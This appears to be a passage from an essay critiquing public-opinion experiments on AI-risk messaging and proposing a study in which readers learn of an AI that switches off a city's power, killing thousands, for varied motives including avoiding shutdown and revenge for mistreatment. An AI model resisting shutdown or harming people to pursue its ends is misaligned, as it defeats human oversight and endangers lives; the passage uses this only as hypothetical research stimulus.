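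The method forces people to choose, which is useful to a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement. But it can only show which messages are stronger than others. It would rank the themes from first to last whether all 18 messages made people determined to act or none did. The test had no control group, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure people's opinions before and after or check whether anyone signed anything. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's results, theirs are about which messages people prefer rather than how messages change opinion.

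Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", was so unpopular that it lowered the average for its whole theme. A better-written message about extinction might have done well. Trippenbach and colleagues had some reason to expect this result, because their June survey had already found that jobs and relationships were promising themes. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they are unlikely to have wanted this result.

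Trippenbach and colleagues explain this failure partly by people's reluctance to think about death. If that were the main reason, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did better than messages about inequality, which isn't lethal. The other explanations fit better, namely that people find it hard to imagine how quickly a technology can improve and respond more to dangers they can connect to their own lives. Nuclear weapons are a familiar danger that involves human decisions, and Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do alone. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people think about AI.

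They also blame films, arguing that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help audiences picture a loss of control but may lead them to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. This is plausible and matches researchers' complaint about ridicule, but the test doesn't compare people who had just seen a film with people who hadn't.

### Testing the machine's motive

None of these experiments isolates obsolescence or punishment. Hoes and Gilardi grouped job losses with bias and misinformation as immediate risks, so their results can't show how people respond to reading that nobody will need them. Trippenbach and colleagues tested jobs separately, but a message about losing work is very different from one about a machine that disposes of useless people, and their six themes don't include punishment. Young and Carpenter's 2018 experiment on science fiction was about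 "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets. Opinions about banning a weapon may be a poor guide to opinions about a superintelligence that acts for itself.

A suitable experiment would be cheap to run. Five groups could read the same short story, in which an AI that controls a city's power supply switches it off and thousands of people die. Only the AI's reason would differ: it has no further use for the residents, they mistreated it, they ignored its orders, they were about to shut it down, or it needed the electricity for a task its owners had given it. A control group would read a story without AI.

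The researchers could then ask readers how likely such a disaster is and what people should do to prevent it. If the AI's motive doesn't change their answers, it wouldn't matter much that journalists and politicians confuse one motive with another. But readers of the story about mistreatment might want AI to be treated more kindly, while readers of the story about the task might want better testing.
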